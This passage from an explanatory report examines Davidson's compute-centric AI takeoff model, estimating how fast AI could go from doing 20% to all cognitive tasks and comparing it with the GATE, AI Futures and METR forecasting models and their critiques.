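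This uncertainty makes it hard to test the narrow-gap view with current systems. If coverage is still below 20%, uneven performance is weak evidence about how quickly coverage will rise once it passes 20%, and advocates of a threshold can say that AI has not reached it yet. Byrnes, who doesn't expect language models to acquire the core, could set all of these results aside. But anyone who does so can't also cite the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index, or in Anthropic's research figures, as evidence that AI is acquiring the core.

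## What the width of the gap does to the speed and date of full automation

We can estimate how long AI would take to go from 20% coverage to full automation by dividing the gap by the OOMs of effective compute that developers gain each year, even though nobody can tell when AI reaches 20%. That pace is hard to estimate because it depends on how much people invest and how much AI speeds up its own development. For a gap of 4 OOMs, Davidson estimated 8 years with human investment alone, 5 years once AI helps with research, and a median of 3 years across many simulations.

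### Eight years without AI's help

Davidson first assumed that people build ever better AI but never put it to work. He expected investment to surge at "wake-up", when AI can readily do about 6% of cognitive tasks and investors recognise what it could be worth. Effective compute in the largest training run then grows.

| Source of growth | Davidson's assumption | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| One training run uses a larger share of the world's AI chips | share grows 72% a year, up to a ceiling | 0.31 |
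| The world spends more on chips | doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Each dollar buys more computation | doubles every 3 years at first, then faster | 0.10 |
| Algorithms improve | efficiency doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |

The 72% is a continuous growth rate, so the share slightly more than doubles each year. Together the four sources add 0.65 OOMs a year, or 0.34 once the share reaches its ceiling. Davidson's totals are a little higher, at 0.7 and 0.4. If the growing share supplies 1 OOM of a 4-OOM gap, the other three sources take about 8 years to supply the remaining 3 OOMs at 0.4 a year.

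Crossing a gap of 2 OOMs would take only 2 to 3 years. In about three years, the growing share again supplies 1 OOM and the other sources supply the second. A developer can raise the share by renting existing chips, which is much quicker than building factories or designing better chips. But Davidson thought in 2023 that the share could grow by only 3 to 4 OOMs, and that only 1 to 2 of those would remain by 2030. If developers reach that limit before AI reaches 20% coverage, crossing even a 2-OOM gap takes 5 years.

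### Five years with AI's help, three in the median simulation

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates investment, research and automation together. It includes obstacles that the simple sum ignores, such as the delay between designing a chip and producing it, and the tendency of extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. Including them raises the estimate from 8 years to 12.

The model then lets AI do some of the research. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output. Developers can also run far more AI workers than there are people, which Davidson guesses could multiply output by up to another four. For a share x of tasks automated,

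research speed-up = somewhere between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³

Research speeds up by 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation, and by 4 to 64 times at 75%. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more research.

As a rough calculation, suppose that coverage x would climb evenly from 20% to 100% over 12 years without AI's help, and that AI speeds up progress by the lower of the two amounts, 1/(1 − x). Each step then takes a fraction 1 − x of the time it would otherwise take. This fraction averages 40% over the whole climb, so AI's help makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast and cuts the 12 years to about 5. Davidson's simulations give the same factor, though they also include diminishing returns to research and a limited supply of compute for experiments.

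He then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. Their median gap was 3.3 OOMs instead of 4, which lowered the median time to about 4 years. The estimate drops by one more year because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already do 40% of research tasks.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
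|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations with a lower compute requirement for AGI (median about 10^31 FLOP) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

All these figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Davidson's own range is wider than the simulated one because he allows for sudden jumps and unmodelled delays. The range is more informative than the median because a ten-month takeoff and a twelve-year one would call for very different preparations.

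### The same division at a faster pace

In the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has since estimated that the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these give roughly 12-fold growth in effective compute, or 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a year. About 0.4 of those OOMs come from developers spending 2.5 times as much each year.

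| Gap | At 1.08 OOMs a year | If spending stopped growing (0.68 OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 11 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 OOMs | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 8 OOMs | 7.4 years | 11.8 years |

If AI's help sped up the crossing by another factor of 2.5, a 4-OOM gap would take 18 months to cross at the faster pace. This estimate may count some of AI's help twice, because AI already contributes to the research behind the 12-fold figure.

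Spending can't grow this quickly for long. At this rate, a $1 billion training run would become a $30 billion one after 3.7 years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group behind AI 2027, says that compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, but that shortages of chips, energy or investment could soon slow them. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows little sign of a slowdown so far, though it doesn't measure effective compute directly.

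### Why a narrower gap can delay AGI

A narrow gap makes takeoff faster, but it can also make AGI arrive later. If the compute needed for AGI is fixed, a narrower gap means AI reaches 20% coverage later, so people have to do more of the research without much help from AI.

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^30 FLOP of effective compute and AGI needs 10^36. Developers gain 0.5 orders of magnitude a year until AI reaches 20% coverage, and 2.5 times as much afterwards.

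| Gap | Compute for 20% coverage | Years to 20% | Years from 20% to 100% | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 10^32 FLOP | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 OOMs | 10^34 FLOP | 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |

The narrower gap shortens takeoff by 1.6 years and delays AGI by 2.4. Davidson found the same ratio in experiments with his full model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* reports that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three. Davidson also concludes that for AGI not to arrive before 2060, the compute requirement would probably have to be very high and the gap would also have to be narrow, because with a wide gap useful AI would arrive early and speed up later progress.

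The result reverses if we hold the 20% point fixed instead. In the same example, if 20% coverage needs 10^32 FLOP and the gap is 2 OOMs, AGI needs only 10^34 FLOP and arrives after 5.6 years instead of 7.2. Evidence for a narrow gap can therefore point to an earlier AGI, if it shows that the hardest tasks are easier than we thought, or to a later one, if it shows that the easiest fifth is harder than we thought.

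### Criticisms of the model

The report's reviewer called the link between narrow gaps and later AGI counter-intuitive, and asked Davidson to flag it wherever it affected a result. A published critique questioned whether the link holds outside the model. Davidson varies the gap while holding everything else fixed, but whatever makes the gap wide could also make partly capable AI less useful for research.

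For example, the tasks AI can't yet do might limit the speed-up from automating the others more than Davidson assumes. The critique strengthened this bottleneck, which cuts the maximum speed-up at 50% automation from 8 times to about 3.5 times. It also widened the gap to 7 orders of magnitude and removed the option of replacing training compute with longer thinking. With all three changes, takeoff was slower and AGI came later. Davidson's result explicitly holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, so this doesn't refute it, but it does make the result a poor guide when several things change together.

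The same critique found that the model's code makes the odd assumption that the difficulty of the easiest tasks depends on the width of the gap. In the central scenario, automating 5% of tasks takes about 10^30.6 FLOP. If the requirement for AGI rises to 10^39 while the 20% point stays at 10^32, the 5% point falls to 10^29.5. Investors then "wake up" about 2.5 years sooner, only because the hardest tasks have become harder.

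Davidson answers that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably more bunched together below it too. This seems reasonable as a general tendency, but it would be wrong if, say, only robotics turned out to be harder than expected. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the easy tasks fixed, crossing the 7-OOM gap took 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson also concedes that his model sets investment by rules of thumb instead of working out what firms would find profitable, which he calls "a significant weakness". He is less worried about its assumption that workers move instantly to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. That could matter for truck drivers, but he doesn't expect AI to take over any single job in AI research completely, and research mainly determines the speed of takeoff. The model also leaves out training data, which could slow takeoff if good data takes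 years to collect.

Nobody has properly tested the model against history. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests starting it in 2012 and checking how well it predicts the next ten years. Some of its inputs have been tested since publication, but the width of the gap has not. Effective compute grew far faster than Davidson assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, newer data moves the model's forecast for AGI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

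### New algorithms and slow adoption

Dividing the gap by an annual rate works only if effective compute grows fairly smoothly. The learning algorithm that Byrnes expects would raise effective compute by several orders of magnitude at once. The Full Takeoff Model can't produce such a jump, because its algorithms improve steadily with research effort. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if a new prompting method or network design had taken AI "over the finish line" within a few years. Davidson allows for this by adding about 10 percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year.

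Slow adoption causes the opposite error. Davidson expects about 3 years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about 10 years between organisations actually using AI for 20% of tasks and using it for over 95%, assuming the AI does what people want. AI companies can start using a new system in their own research much sooner because they need fewer approvals and don't have to win over customers. The research loop could therefore run at full speed while most workplaces have hardly changed.

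### How newer models treat the same interval

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) keeps Davidson's basic idea that effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do, but it has an imaginary planner decide investment. The planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. It invests long before AI pays off, and spending on compute can exceed 10% of world output. Greenblatt's review praises how GATE models people earning money from AI and spending it on more chip factories.

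GATE also lets AI think for longer to make up for a smaller training run. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), multiplies the cost of running AI on a task by

(training compute the task needs ÷ compute in the largest training run)^m

whenever the task needs more than the largest run provides. If m is 1, AI can do a task that needs ten times the available training compute at ten times the usual running cost. The model sets a maximum for this multiplier, beyond which the task stays out of reach. Longer thinking brings AGI closer, but it doesn't necessarily shorten takeoff, because it also lets AI reach 20% coverage sooner.

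In the GATE model, most tasks become automatable within two decades, and the largest economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as automation spreads. The AI Futures Project reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under the model's median settings. Epoch AI warns against reading such results as precise predictions. For example, the planner in the default settings immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which is unrealistic. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* adds that economic growth in the model rises sharply well before AI can do most tasks.

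The AI Futures Model tracks AI research through a series of milestones instead of using the 20% and 100% points. The first is an automated coder that can replace a company's whole programming staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Next comes an AI researcher as good as the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments, and eventually superintelligence. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gives a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. This interval starts and ends at higher levels of ability than Davidson's, so the two can't be compared directly.

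This model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, which is uncertain in much the same way as the width of the gap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing this setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative replaces time horizons with rougher but more direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research. It doesn't treat programming and research judgement as separate skills, so it predicts when AI will take over AI research but not how quickly superintelligence would follow.
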